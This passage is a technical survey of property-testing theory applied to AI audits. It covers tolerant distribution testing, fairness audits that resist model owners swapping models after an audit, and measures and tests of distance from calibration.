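These guarantees cover only distributions that are exactly equal or far apart. Suppose the code generator is uniform except that 123456 comes up an extra one time in 200. Its distance from uniform is only 0.01, but its collision rate is 26 times the uniform value, because the extra 123456s match one another. A second generator makes half the codes 10% too likely and the other half 10% too unlikely. Its distance is 0.1, but its collision rate is only 1% above the uniform value. A collision test sensitive enough to reject the second generator will also reject the first, even though the first is ten times closer to uniform.

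An auditor who thinks the first generator acceptable needs a tolerant test, with thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ on the distance between p and q. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many samples this takes. Researchers already knew the answer at two extremes. For a fixed ε₂, exact equality takes on the order of √n samples, and a test with ε₁ equal to half of ε₂ takes on the order of n/log n. The theorem fills in the range between. With ρ = ε₁/ε₂², a tolerant identity test needs at most on the order of

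√n/ε₂² + n · max(ρ, ρ²)

samples, and at least the same expression with n/log n in place of n in the second term. The upper bound requires ε₁ to be below some fixed fraction of ε₂. Tolerant closeness testing adds the term n^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3) to both bounds.

Dividing both thresholds by ten multiplies ρ by ten, and the test then needs many more samples, even though the ratio ε₁/ε₂ is unchanged. The table gives the order of magnitude of the number of samples for a million outcomes and ε₂ = 0.1, ignoring constants and keeping only the largest term.

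| Inner threshold ε₁ | Samples needed, lower bound | Samples that suffice, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.02 | 290,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,800,000 | 7,200,000 |

Tolerance up to about 0.001 does not change the order of the number of samples needed. Earlier analyses had shown this only up to ε₂/√n, which is 0.0001 here. At ε₁ = 0.05, the lower bound is 18 times the number of samples needed to test exact equality, and the auditor needs more samples than there are outcomes. The 7.2 million in the last row comes from older distance estimators, beginning with work by Gregory and Paul Valiant. For thresholds in a fixed ratio, these estimators match the lower bound up to constant factors.

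### The test statistic

The auditor takes m samples from each distribution, simulating those from q if q is known, and counts how often each outcome appears. If Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the two counts for outcome i, the test computes

Z = Σ ((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) / fᵢ

and passes the system if Z is below a cut-off. The numerator is a form of collision counting. An outcome that appears twice in one sample and never in the other adds 2, and an outcome that appears once in each subtracts 2. On average the numerator equals m²(pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is zero if the distributions agree.

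The divisor fᵢ, which the auditor estimates from a separate batch of samples, keeps a few outcomes from dominating the total. When m is smaller than n, fᵢ is roughly the expected number of times the outcome appears in the two samples combined, with a minimum of 1. An outcome with counts of 500 and 400 has a numerator of 9,100, but after division by about 900 it adds only about 10. When m is at least n, fᵢ also grows with the estimated difference |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Canonne and colleagues introduced this term, which limits the effect of any single outcome where the difference is large.

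The ratio ρ comes from comparing the size of Z on each side of the promise gap. When m is smaller than n, the average of Z is at most about mε₁ for a system that should pass and at least about m²ε₂²/n for a system that should fail. The second bound is larger than the first when m exceeds nε₁/ε₂², which is nρ. For larger m, the same comparison gives nρ². The threshold ε₂ is squared because the bad system that is hardest to catch spreads its deviation thinly over all the outcomes. Z grows in proportion to ε₁ for the good system most likely to fail, which concentrates its deviation on a few outcomes.

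The auditor doesn't have to choose ε₁ before running the test. As the number of samples grows, the same procedure tolerates larger deviations.

### Why other tests can't do much better

The lower bound extends the two-point method, which earlier gave the minimum number of queries for a rate. It replaces the two fixed distributions with two random procedures for generating distributions. One generates distributions close to uniform and the other generates distributions far from uniform, but samples from the two kinds of distribution look alike.

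Two recipes for assigning probabilities to n outcomes show how this can happen. Recipe A sets 99% of the probabilities to exactly 1/n and each of the rest to either 0 or 2/n, with equal chances. Recipe B sets each probability to either 0.9/n or 1.1/n, also with equal chances. (Both need a slight adjustment to make the probabilities add up to 1.) The distance from uniform is about 0.01 under A and 0.1 under B. The averages of pᵢ, pᵢ² and pᵢ³ are the same under both, so the expected numbers of matching pairs and triples are too. To tell the recipes apart, the auditor has to look at outcomes that appear at least four times. In 100,000 draws from a million outcomes, the expected number of sets of four matching draws is only about four, and it differs by about 1% between the recipes.

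These averages are called moments. Canonne and colleagues construct recipes that agree on a number of moments proportional to log n, which makes the counts they produce across all n outcomes nearly impossible to tell apart. They find suitable recipes by solving an optimisation problem that holds A's distance to ε₁, requires the moments to match, and maximises B's distance.

Between the two extremes, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of log n, or about 14 for a million outcomes. The statistic Z uses only the first two moments, and Canonne and colleagues suggest that removing the factor may require a statistic that uses higher moments. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed it. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) and *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) both still give the known rates only up to logarithmic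 factors.

### When exact equality is the wrong question

Kania and colleagues take their main example from particle physics. Physicists compare collider data with the predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, but they compute those predictions with simulators that are slightly wrong. Given enough data, a test of exact equality will reject the predictions because of the simulator's errors, even if the theory is right.

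AI audits face the same difficulty. Rounding on different hardware can slightly change a model's output probabilities, and artificial requests never match real ones exactly. If an auditor tests such systems for exact equality, collecting more data only makes the systems more certain to fail. Testing for equality takes relatively little data because the test has to pass only perfect matches, which an auditor will seldom see. A failed test shows that two distributions differ, which the auditor could usually have assumed, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

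For a fixed number of samples, a test that tolerates some distance is less sensitive than one that checks for an exact match. At the rates Kania and colleagues quote, an auditor with 100 million samples over a million outcomes can detect a departure from an exact match of about 0.003 in total variation distance. To tolerate a distance of 0.1 with the same data, the auditor needs a promise gap of about 0.1, some thirty times as wide.

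How much tolerance an auditor can allow without more data also depends on the test statistic. Kania and colleagues study a simplified problem with d noisy measurements, where the standard chi-squared test adds up their squares. Adding up their absolute values detects departures from an exact match about as well, but allows d^(1/4) times as much tolerance without more data, which is ten times as much with 10,000 measurements.

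### How the price varies between properties

For some properties of Boolean functions, tolerance raises the number of queries needed far more than it raises the number of samples needed for distributions. In *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, Fischer and Fortnow (2006) constructed a property that an ordinary test can check with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the input's size, and proved that no tolerant test can do the same. The input consists of a huge number of copies of one function, plus a short key that encodes the same information in a highly redundant form. An ordinary test checks that the copies agree with one another and with the key, then reads the answer from the key in a few queries. But the key is a negligible share of the input, so erasing it hardly changes the distance to the property. A tolerant test must therefore still accept the input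 without the key, which requires answering a hard question from the copies alone.

Fischer and Fortnow's second construction forces every tolerant test to make at least n^c queries for some positive c, where n is now the length of the input. *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) raised this lower bound to almost n, so a tolerant test has to read nearly the whole input, while an ordinary test still makes a constant number of queries.

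Fischer and Fortnow designed their properties to produce this gap, but it can also arise for properties that an auditor might care about. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its inputs, such as a lending rule that uses only five of the 200 fields on a form. Tolerant testing of juntas is much harder than ordinary testing. Linear juntas depend on k parities of the inputs instead of k individual inputs. *Exponential Quantum Advantage in Testing Fourier Dimensionality* (2026) finds that tolerance does not make linear juntas harder to test, at least in how the difficulty grows with k.

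Tolerance also requires only a fairly modest increase in queries for dense graphs, where the tester checks whether pairs of points are linked. Fischer and Ilan Newman showed that any property with a constant-query test also has a constant-query distance estimator, but their conversion could increase the number of queries by a tower of exponentials. Fiat and Ron (2020), in *On Efficient Distance Approximation for Graph Properties*, left open whether a polynomial increase is always enough. Carenini and Seth (2026), in *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss*, proved that it is. Among all graphs on the same points, they minimise the distance from the original graph plus a penalty, which is twice the probability that the ordinary test rejects the candidate. A candidate far from the property has too large a penalty to give the minimum, so the minimum is close to the true distance.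 They then show how to estimate this minimum from a small sample of points.

These differences arise partly from which parts of the input a test queries. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues recall that a test is automatically somewhat tolerant if each of its queries is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input, since it will probably miss a small flaw. Fischer and Fortnow's test instead directs many of its queries at the tiny key. An audit that relies on a small but informative record, such as a log kept by the model owner, may have the same weakness, because passing a good system with a damaged log would take many queries.

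For distributions, the known gaps between ordinary and tolerant testing are smaller. In *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) consider properties that don't depend on the outcomes' names, such as being uniform or having at most k possible outcomes. They prove that if an ordinary test needs Λ samples, a tolerant one needs at most about Λ², ignoring logarithmic factors. An ordinary test with Λ samples rarely draws any outcome less likely than 1/Λ² twice, so its result can't depend on how probability is arranged among such outcomes. At most Λ² outcomes are more likely than that, and the tolerant test can estimate their probabilities directly.

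Uniformity nearly reaches this limit, since the number of samples needed rises from √n to n/log n. For properties that do depend on the outcomes' names, Chakraborty and colleagues have only partial results, but they know of no example with a more than quadratic increase. A quadratic increase is still serious when Λ is 1,000 or more.

### Reducing the cost

A 20-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms, so even a test that needs only √n samples for n outcomes would need 10⁴⁰ samples, which is infeasible. An auditor who wants to compare distributions of replies has to ask a different question, assume something about the distributions, or get better access.

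If the auditor merges outcomes into categories, the test compares how often each category occurs instead of comparing the full distributions. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant identity test over s outcomes that needs on the order of (s + log(1/δ))/g² samples, where g is the promise gap. With 100 categories of replies and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, this comes to about 41,000 samples for a 5% error probability, again ignoring constants. Merging never increases the distance between two distributions, so a failure on the categories is also evidence that the full distributions differ. But merging can reduce the distance, and a pass gives no information about differences within a category. For example, an audit that only separates refusals from other replies measures just the refusal rate, and two models with the same rate could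 give very different answers when they don't refuse.

An auditor can use fewer samples if they can be confident that the distribution has a particular structure. A record with d yes-or-no fields has 2^d possible values, so a general uniformity test needs about 2^(d/2) samples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) studies distributions that a decision tree of size s can describe. Its identity test for these needs only d^(O(log(s/ε))) samples, which is far fewer when d is large and the tree is small. The guarantee doesn't hold if no such tree describes the system's outputs, and an auditor with black-box access may find that hard to check.

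Concentration is a safer structure to rely on. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if s outcomes carry nearly all the probability, a number of samples proportional to s is enough to learn the distribution approximately. The auditor doesn't need to know these outcomes or how many there are in advance, because the procedure adapts to the samples. This suits a language model's distribution over the next word, which is often concentrated on a handful of candidates out of many thousands. It helps much less with long replies, because the same reply may hardly ever appear twice.

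Conditional sampling requires better access. The auditor names a set of outcomes and receives a draw from p restricted to that set. By naming two outcomes, the auditor can compare their probabilities directly, however rare both are. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) summarises how much this reduces the number of samples needed. If the auditor can choose each set after seeing earlier answers, uniformity and identity testing take about 1/ε² samples, regardless of n. For closeness testing, the dependence on n falls to log log n. Kamath proves that closeness testing takes about (log n)/ε² samples, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, if the auditor must choose all the sets in advance. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, this is between 1,000 and 2,000, compared with about 215,000 ordinary samples.

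These conditional tests check for exact equality and are not guaranteed to accept a near match. A tolerant version exists for a more limited kind of access, in which the auditor may restrict draws to an interval of an ordered list of outcomes. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (2025) bounds the number of queries this version needs by 1/g⁴ times a factor that depends on the distributions, where g is the promise gap, so halving the gap can require 16 times as many queries.

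A chatbot's ordinary interface doesn't offer conditional samples. Asking it to choose between two answers changes the prompt, and with it the distribution under test. Discarding every reply outside the chosen set does give conditional samples, but if the set has probability one in a million, each useful reply takes about a million queries. The model's owner could let the auditor restrict its outputs directly, but the auditor would have to trust that the restricted outputs come from the same model the public uses. The owner could instead supply evidence about the distribution through an interactive proof.

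## Theorems on fairness and calibration audits

Many fairness standards concern how a model's decisions relate to a protected attribute, such as sex or race. The simplest requires the model to ignore the attribute. To test this, an auditor sends the model two applications that differ only in the attribute and compares the decisions.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call such a pair responsive if the two decisions differ, and score a model by the share s of all pairs that are responsive. One responsive pair proves that the attribute affects decisions, so the auditor can apply the zero-failure rule to randomly drawn pairs. To have 95% confidence of catching a model with a score of 1%, the auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries. A model that ignores the attribute never fails if it always gives the same answer to the same input. A chatbot that draws its replies at random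 may answer two identical applications differently, so the auditor has to fix the random numbers or compare rates.

The distance to the property is smaller than s, because changing one of the two decisions is enough to repair a responsive pair. The distance is s/2 if both versions of each application are equally common, and s/10 if one version has a tenth of each pair's weight. As with demographic parity, the distance understates unfairness to small groups, so the score s is better to use in a standard.

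The flip test doesn't detect proxies. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a home zip code that stands in for race in loan decisions. Suppose a lender approves everyone from certain zip codes and no one else, and 60% of one group and 30% of another live there. Changing an applicant's race never changes the decision, yet the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Approval rates can also be equal when changing the group does change decisions. A lender might require a credit score of 600 from one group and 560 from the other, and so approve exactly 40% of each. Every applicant who scores between 560 and 600 then forms a responsive pair.

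### Parity as independence

Demographic parity means that the decision is statistically independent of group membership. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing* that certifying parity is therefore a case of tolerant distribution testing. The auditor draws records, notes the group and decision in each, and tests whether the joint distribution of group and decision is close to one in which they are independent.

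With two groups and two decisions, there are four possible outcomes. Let w be one group's share of the population and Δ the parity gap. If decisions were independent of group, the share of people who belong to that group and are approved would be w times the overall approval rate. The actual share differs from this by w(1−w)Δ, and the other three shares differ from their values under independence by the same amount, so the ℓ1 distance between the actual distribution and the independent one is 4w(1−w)Δ.

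The distance from independence equals the parity gap when the groups are the same size, but it is only about a twenty-fifth of the gap when one group makes up 1% of the population. A lender that approves half of the majority and nobody from that minority is only 0.02 from independence, so comparing the groups' approval rates directly is safer.

Parity is also only one kind of fairness. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, list three families of measures:

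- *Independence* includes demographic parity.
- *Separation* requires decisions to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. Equalized odds belongs here.
- *Sufficiency* requires the true outcome to be independent of the group among people who received the same prediction.

Separation and sufficiency both depend on true outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the earlier paper, Godinot's group remarks that certifying such properties in the same way isn't straightforward. Parity also doesn't restrict which members of a group are approved, so a lender that approves the most creditworthy 40% of one group and a random 40% of the other satisfies it exactly.

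### Tracking the models that remain possible

A test of independence applies to the model that answered the queries, but the owner may replace that model after the audit. Yan and Zhang show how much this can matter with an example in *Active Fairness Auditing*. One group has 2n people, where n = 1/ε², and the owner can use a model that approves any subset of them. The model refuses everyone in the other group, so the parity gap is the first group's approval rate.

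A random sample of n people estimates this rate to within about ε. The owner can then move the gap by up to 1/2 by switching to a model that gives the same answers on the sample but different answers elsewhere. For example, with ε = 0.05, the auditor has checked 400 of 800 people. If the first model refused all 800, its replacement can approve the 400 who were not checked, and repeating the audit queries would not detect the change.

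A manipulation-proof audit estimates the parity gap to within ε, even if the owner switches to another model that is consistent with every earlier answer. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the class of models the owner uses, such as linear classifiers, and has enough unlabelled records to calculate any model's parity gap. The auditor tracks the version space, the set of models in the class that agree with all the answers so far. Its diameter is the difference between the largest and smallest parity gaps in the set. Once the diameter is at most 2ε, the auditor can stop and report the midpoint of those two gaps.

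The number of queries this takes in the worst case follows from a recursion. For a version space V, let V[x,y] be the models in V that answer y on input x. Then

Cost(V) = 0 if the diameter of V is at most 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(V[x,y]).

One can read this as a game in which the auditor picks the input that will leave the fewest queries still to make, and an opponent picks the answer that leaves the most. An auditor who plays optimally on the full class H needs at most Cost(H) queries, and Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic strategy can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer.

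Suppose the first group's credit scores are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the owner approves everyone above some cut-off. The class has 1,001 models, one for each cut-off. A query about an applicant with a score near the middle eliminates about half of them. For ε = 0.05, four queries reduce the 1,001 models to at most 63, whose parity gaps differ by no more than 0.062. This bound is certain, whereas random sampling takes about 740 queries to estimate the same rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

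#### Comparison with sampling and learning

Random sampling can also be manipulation-proof if the sample is large enough to be accurate for every model in the class at once, because two models that agree on such a sample must have similar parity gaps. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, on the order of ln|H|/ε² queries are enough, where |H| is the number of models in the class, so Cost(H) is at most of this order. For the 1,001 cut-offs, ln|H| is about 7. For a neural network with a billion 8-bit weights, it could be as high as 5.5 billion, which makes the guarantee useless.

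The auditor could instead reconstruct the model by active learning, which chooses the most informative inputs to query. If the reconstruction disagrees with the real model on a share α of inputs, their parity gaps differ by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. Learning a linear classifier with d input fields takes about d·ln(1/ε) queries under favourable distributions. Ignoring constants, an audit with ten fields and ε = 0.01 would take about 46 queries this way, compared with 10,000 by sampling. Yan and Zhang prove that Cost(H) is at most of the same order as the bound for a standard active-learning method.

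Neither comparison helps with very flexible models. The usual measure of a model class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Yan and Zhang show that for classes of VC dimension d ≥ 1,600, some cases need on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries even just to estimate the current model's gap. When d is larger than 1/ε², choosing queries cleverly saves almost no queries compared with random sampling.

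A manipulation-proof audit can require far more queries than an estimate. If the owner's model can approve any subset of n people and the auditor wants an accuracy of 1/4, a handful of random queries is enough for an estimate, however large n is. A manipulation-proof audit has to query about half of the n people. So does a deterministic auditor who wants only the estimate, because the owner could predict which people the auditor will query, refuse them, and approve everyone else. Random queries protect the estimate if the owner builds the model in advance, but not if the owner can replace it after learning the queries.

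Choosing the best queries is computationally hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a practical algorithm that trains a stand-in for the owner's model. It then considers the models that agree with the stand-in on the queries chosen so far, and looks for the two with the largest and smallest gaps. If those gaps are too far apart, the algorithm adds inputs on which at least one of the two models disagrees with the stand-in. If the owner's answers contradict the stand-in, the algorithm retrains it. The number of queries can exceed Cost(H) by a factor that depends on how many mistakes the learner makes while training the stand-in, times logarithmic terms.

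#### Slicing the unfairness scale

The property tests described earlier, one for each slice of width ε on the unfairness scale, would need to reject models that differ from every model in the slice on more than pε of inputs. By the bound on reconstruction errors, any model whose gap lies more than ε outside the slice differs by at least this much, so the test would reject it.

A model just outside the slice falls in the tester's promise gap and may pass. The auditor can report the midpoint of any slice that the model passes, and this midpoint is within 1.5ε of the true gap. For ε = 0.05 this would take about 20 tests, each with an error probability small enough to keep the total error probability acceptable.

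### When the owner can fit any answers

Without knowledge of the model class, the auditor has to allow for every possible function. Godinot and colleagues (the 2024 paper) calculate the diameter exactly in this case. For an audit set S, they prove that it equals

2 − (share of group 1 in S + share of group 2 in S).

The signed parity gap runs from −1 to 1, so the diameter is at most 2. An audit that covers 10% of each group reduces it to 1.8. The diameter depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, not on which people they are or whether earlier answers guide the choice, so no strategy beats random sampling with the same group proportions. A similar result holds for models that can reproduce any answers on the audit set while following group membership almost perfectly everywhere else. For a system with far more possible inputs than the auditor can try, the diameter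 is nearly 2 and the audit gives practically no protection against a replacement.

In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how far the owner can widen the gap after an audit of B people. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the owner would want to reverse, namely those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other. If the larger group has s_max members, the owner can always increase the gap by at least (N − B)/s_max. This bound is exact when the groups are equal in size.

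For example, take two groups of 1,000 people with approval rates of 60% and 50%. The owner wants to reverse 400 refusals and 500 approvals, so N is 900. After an audit of 300 people, the owner can still widen the gap by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7. Keeping the increase to 0.05 would take 850 queries, even for an auditor who knew which people to ask about. An auditor who chose people at random would need to query about 1,890 of the 2,000.

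An audit set made up only of people whose decisions the owner might reverse gives a badly distorted estimate of the current gap, because it contains no approvals from the favoured group and no refusals from the other. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample must estimate the gap to within α. If the auditor takes equal numbers from two groups of equal size, at most (B/2)(1 + Δ + α) of the queries can go to people whose decisions the owner might reverse. In the example, with α = 0.05, the owner can then widen the gap by about 0.73, compared with about 0.77 if the auditor draws 300 people at random. Requiring the sample to estimate the gap accurately thus removes most of the benefit of choosing it rather than drawing it at random.

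These figures apply to an owner who wants the widest possible gap and can build any model. A lender that also has to make money would have less freedom, because many models that maximise the gap would make poor lending decisions.

### What explanations add

An owner who won't reveal a model may still agree to explain its decisions. Yadav and colleagues study how much these explanations reduce the number of queries needed to tell whether a given input field affects decisions. Their (ε, δ)-auditor must answer "yes" with probability at least 1−δ if the share of responsive pairs is above ε, and must always answer "no" if the share is zero. The definition sets no requirement between zero and ε, so the promise gap has width ε. They assume the owner's answers and explanations are truthful.

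The savings depend on the kind of explanation:

- *Counterfactuals.* The owner returns the nearest input that would receive the opposite decision. A linear classifier adds up the fields with fixed weights and compares the total with a cut-off, so the shortest way across the cut-off changes each field in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual leaves the field unchanged, its weight is zero. One query settles the matter with no chance of error.
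- *Anchors.* The owner returns a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case this region tells the auditor nothing new, and auditing a linear classifier with d fields takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, as many as learning it without explanations.
- *Decision paths.* For a decision tree, the owner returns the sequence of checks that led to the decision. The auditor alters inputs to explore other branches until the field appears or no branches remain. In the worst case the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

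For a tree with 10,000 nodes and ε = 1%, the random flip test may well take fewer queries than the path method. But the path method also works for ε = 0, so it leaves no promise gap.

This difference matters for systems near the boundary. Suppose a linear classifier gives the field such a small weight that the field changes one decision in a million. The counterfactual auditor will answer "yes", and an auditor who tries 299 random pairs will almost certainly answer "no". Both auditors meet the definition for ε = 1%. If the verdict has legal consequences, the standard has to specify how to treat such a model, because the guarantee allows either answer.

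Yadav and colleagues also identify a limit on what queries can determine. A property is testable in their sense only if any two models that give the same output on every input also have the same score. Sensitivity to a field meets this condition, but permission to use the training data does not, since lawful and unlawful data could produce the same function.

### When the owner may update the model

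Manipulation-proof audits require the owner to keep the model's answers on the audit set unchanged. In *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, Godinot and colleagues object that ordinary retraining changes some answers, so an honest owner could break this rule by accident. They propose allowing a limited number of changes. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) add that if the audit set is informative enough to determine the model, keeping its answers fixed prevents almost any real update.

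In Ajarra and Basu's framework, the owner instead tells the auditor which class of models, F, the replacement will come from. The auditor doesn't need to know the current model's class and sees only random records with the current model's decisions. Weak auditing means finding one model in F whose parity gap matches the current model's as closely as F allows, to within ε. Strong auditing means identifying all the models in F that preserve the gap, which they call the prospect class. The owner could then switch to any of these models without a new audit.

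For a finite class, weak auditing takes on the order of (18/ε²)·ln(8|F|/δ) records, or about 86,000 with 1,000 candidate models and ε and δ both at 0.05. For infinite classes, the number of records depends on a new measure, the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). It resembles the VC dimension but treats labellings as equivalent if they discriminate between the groups in the same way.

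For example, linear classifiers in the plane can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, so their VC dimension is 3. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, the eight labellings produce only five different parity gaps, and the SP dimension is log₂5, about 2.3. Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing needs at least on the order of SP/ε² records, and that this is nearly enough when both groups are well represented. A class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and no class with infinite VC dimension is auditable in either sense.

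Real neural networks have finitely many parameters, so the theorem doesn't rule out auditing them. But if a network's class had an SP dimension of a million, the bound for ε = 0.05 would be on the order of 400 million records. The bound counts every record the auditor sees. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor has plenty of unlabelled records. Such an auditor could run a candidate model on those records to find its gap, without any more decisions from the current model.

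Strong auditing is harder because the auditor must not miss any suitable model. For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu only estimate the share of models that preserve the gap by sampling from the class at random, so the result depends on how the models are sampled. The prospect class contains only models with about the same gap as before. It therefore excludes updates that shrink the gap, which a regulator who sets an upper limit on the gap would want to allow.

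### Distance from calibration

A model that outputs probabilities instead of decisions is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk of heart disease, 10% should have it. Perfect calibration is rare in practice, so an auditor needs a way to measure how far a model is from it.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of that distance from property testing. The distance is the smallest average change in a model's predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 90% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. Changing every forecast to 50% would make them calibrated, at an average change of 0.4. No smaller change would work, because the average forecast has to fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

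The most common measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups cases that received exactly the same prediction and averages the difference between prediction and observed frequency across the groups. Błasiok and colleagues use an example with two equally common inputs to show why ECE fails as a measure of distance from calibration. The outcome is always 0 for the first input and always 1 for the second. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, although its distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

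A small expected calibration error (ECE) proves that a model is close to calibrated, but a model with a large ECE may also be close to calibrated, so an audit based on ECE can wrongly fail it. In general, auditors can't estimate ECE from a finite sample, because a model may never give the same prediction twice.

Practitioners usually deal with this by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In the example with two inputs, bins of equal width give an error of 0 if the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even. Wide bins can also hide errors. If a model predicts 0.1 for half of all cases and 0.4 for the rest, and the event occurs in 25% of each half, a bin from 0 to 0.5 shows no error. Błasiok and colleagues suggest adding the width of the widest bin to the binned error, which gives an upper limit on the distance. With bins of width 0.1, a binned error of 0.03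 means the distance is at most 0.13.

Scoring rules that reward accuracy have a different flaw. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 0.25 for a model that predicts 50% for every toss of a fair coin, even though that model is perfectly calibrated and nobody could predict the tosses better.

#### What predictions and outcomes can't reveal

Most calibration measures use only pairs of predictions and outcomes, not the inputs. This makes them easy to apply, but Błasiok and colleagues prove that such pairs cannot determine the distance from calibration to within a constant factor. The best possible approximation is quadratic, meaning that the same data can be consistent with distances of about α and about α².

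Suppose a model predicts 40% for half of all cases and 60% for the other half, and the event occurs in half of each group. If every case is a fair coin toss, the only calibrated prediction is 50% for every case, so the model's distance from calibration is 0.1.

But perhaps the inputs fully determine the outcomes. Then one can change the predictions to 50% for a sixth of the cases, half of them events from the 40% group and half non-events from the 60% group. Events now make up exactly 40%, 50% and 60% of the three resulting groups, and the average change in prediction is only 0.017. Prediction–outcome pairs have the same distribution in both situations, so no test based on these pairs can reliably pass models at 0.02 and fail those at 0.1, however many pairs it uses. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) uses a similar construction and extends the quadratic limit to a related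 quantity, the upper distance, for any sample size that doesn't grow with the number of different predictions.

Błasiok and colleagues identify measures that come as close as this limit allows. One of them, smooth calibration error, multiplies each case's error by a weight that depends on the prediction, and takes the largest average that any allowed weights produce. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and two weights can differ by no more than their predictions do. For the model that predicts 0.499 and 0.501, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors nearly cancel and the result is about 0.0005. The measure is always within a factor of two of the lower distance, the smallest distance consistent with the predictions and outcomes.

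#### A fast test

Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, treat calibration auditing as a property testing problem. Given n pairs of predictions and outcomes, a tester must accept if the model is perfectly calibrated and reject if its lower distance to calibration is at least ε. About 1/ε² pairs are necessary and sufficient. Tests based on binned ECE need at least about 1/ε^2.5 pairs. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 pairs instead of 10,000.

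Hu and colleagues mainly improve the running time. Calculating the smooth calibration error means choosing n weights subject to a limit on how much each pair can differ. General-purpose methods take at least on the order of n² steps. Hu and colleagues observe that if the predictions are sorted, the limit only needs to be enforced between neighbours. This turns the problem into sending goods through a simple network at the lowest cost, which they solve in about n·log²n steps. For a million cases, that is roughly 400 million steps instead of a trillion.

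The same algorithm works as a tolerant test if the outer threshold is at least four times the inner one. Any test based on smooth calibration error needs some such factor, however much data the auditor has, because the measure only approximates the lower distance. For narrower promise gaps, Hu and colleagues give a slower algorithm that estimates the lower distance directly. It takes up to about n²·log n steps and works for any gap larger than about 1/√n.

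A pass is still weaker than it may appear. Under the bounds of Błasiok and colleagues, the true distance can be as large as four times the square root of the lower distance, so a lower distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the true distance is at most 0.4.

#### Why seeing the inputs doesn't solve the problem

An auditor who also sees the inputs can in principle determine the true distance. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that this is difficult even with complete information. Every calibrated predictor corresponds to a way of dividing the inputs into groups and predicting each group's average outcome, and 20 inputs can be divided in about 52 trillion ways.

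If all inputs are equally likely and each has a fixed outcome, an algorithm can find the best division in about |X|⁴ steps, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. This works because there are then only two types of input, and an optimal division never needs to change the order of predictions within a type. If either condition fails, exact computation is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems widely believed to have no efficient solution. Qiao's proof relates the task to the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two sets with equal sums. An algorithm can still approximate the answer to within a fixed ε in polynomial time, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε.

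Estimating the distance from samples is a separate difficulty. Qiao proves that estimating it to within ε takes at least on the order of √|X|/ε samples, and that on the order of |X|/ε² are enough. The square root comes from the birthday paradox, as in uniformity testing, because the auditor has to see an input more than once to learn whether its outcome is fixed or random. A form with 40 yes-or-no fields has about a trillion possible inputs, so for ε = 0.1 the lower bound is about 10 million samples, again ignoring constants.

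A much smaller sample gives a one-sided guarantee. With about 1/ε³ samples, whatever the number of possible inputs, the distance calculated from the sample will almost certainly not exceed the true distance by more than ε. If the calculated distance is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the auditor can be confident that the true distance is at least 0.2 and can fail the model. A small calculated distance does not show that the true distance is small. In the example with predictions of 40% and 60%, a large sample in which no input appears twice gives a distance of at most about 0.017, even if every outcome is a coin toss and the true distance is 0.1.

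## What testing by queries cannot show about safety and capability

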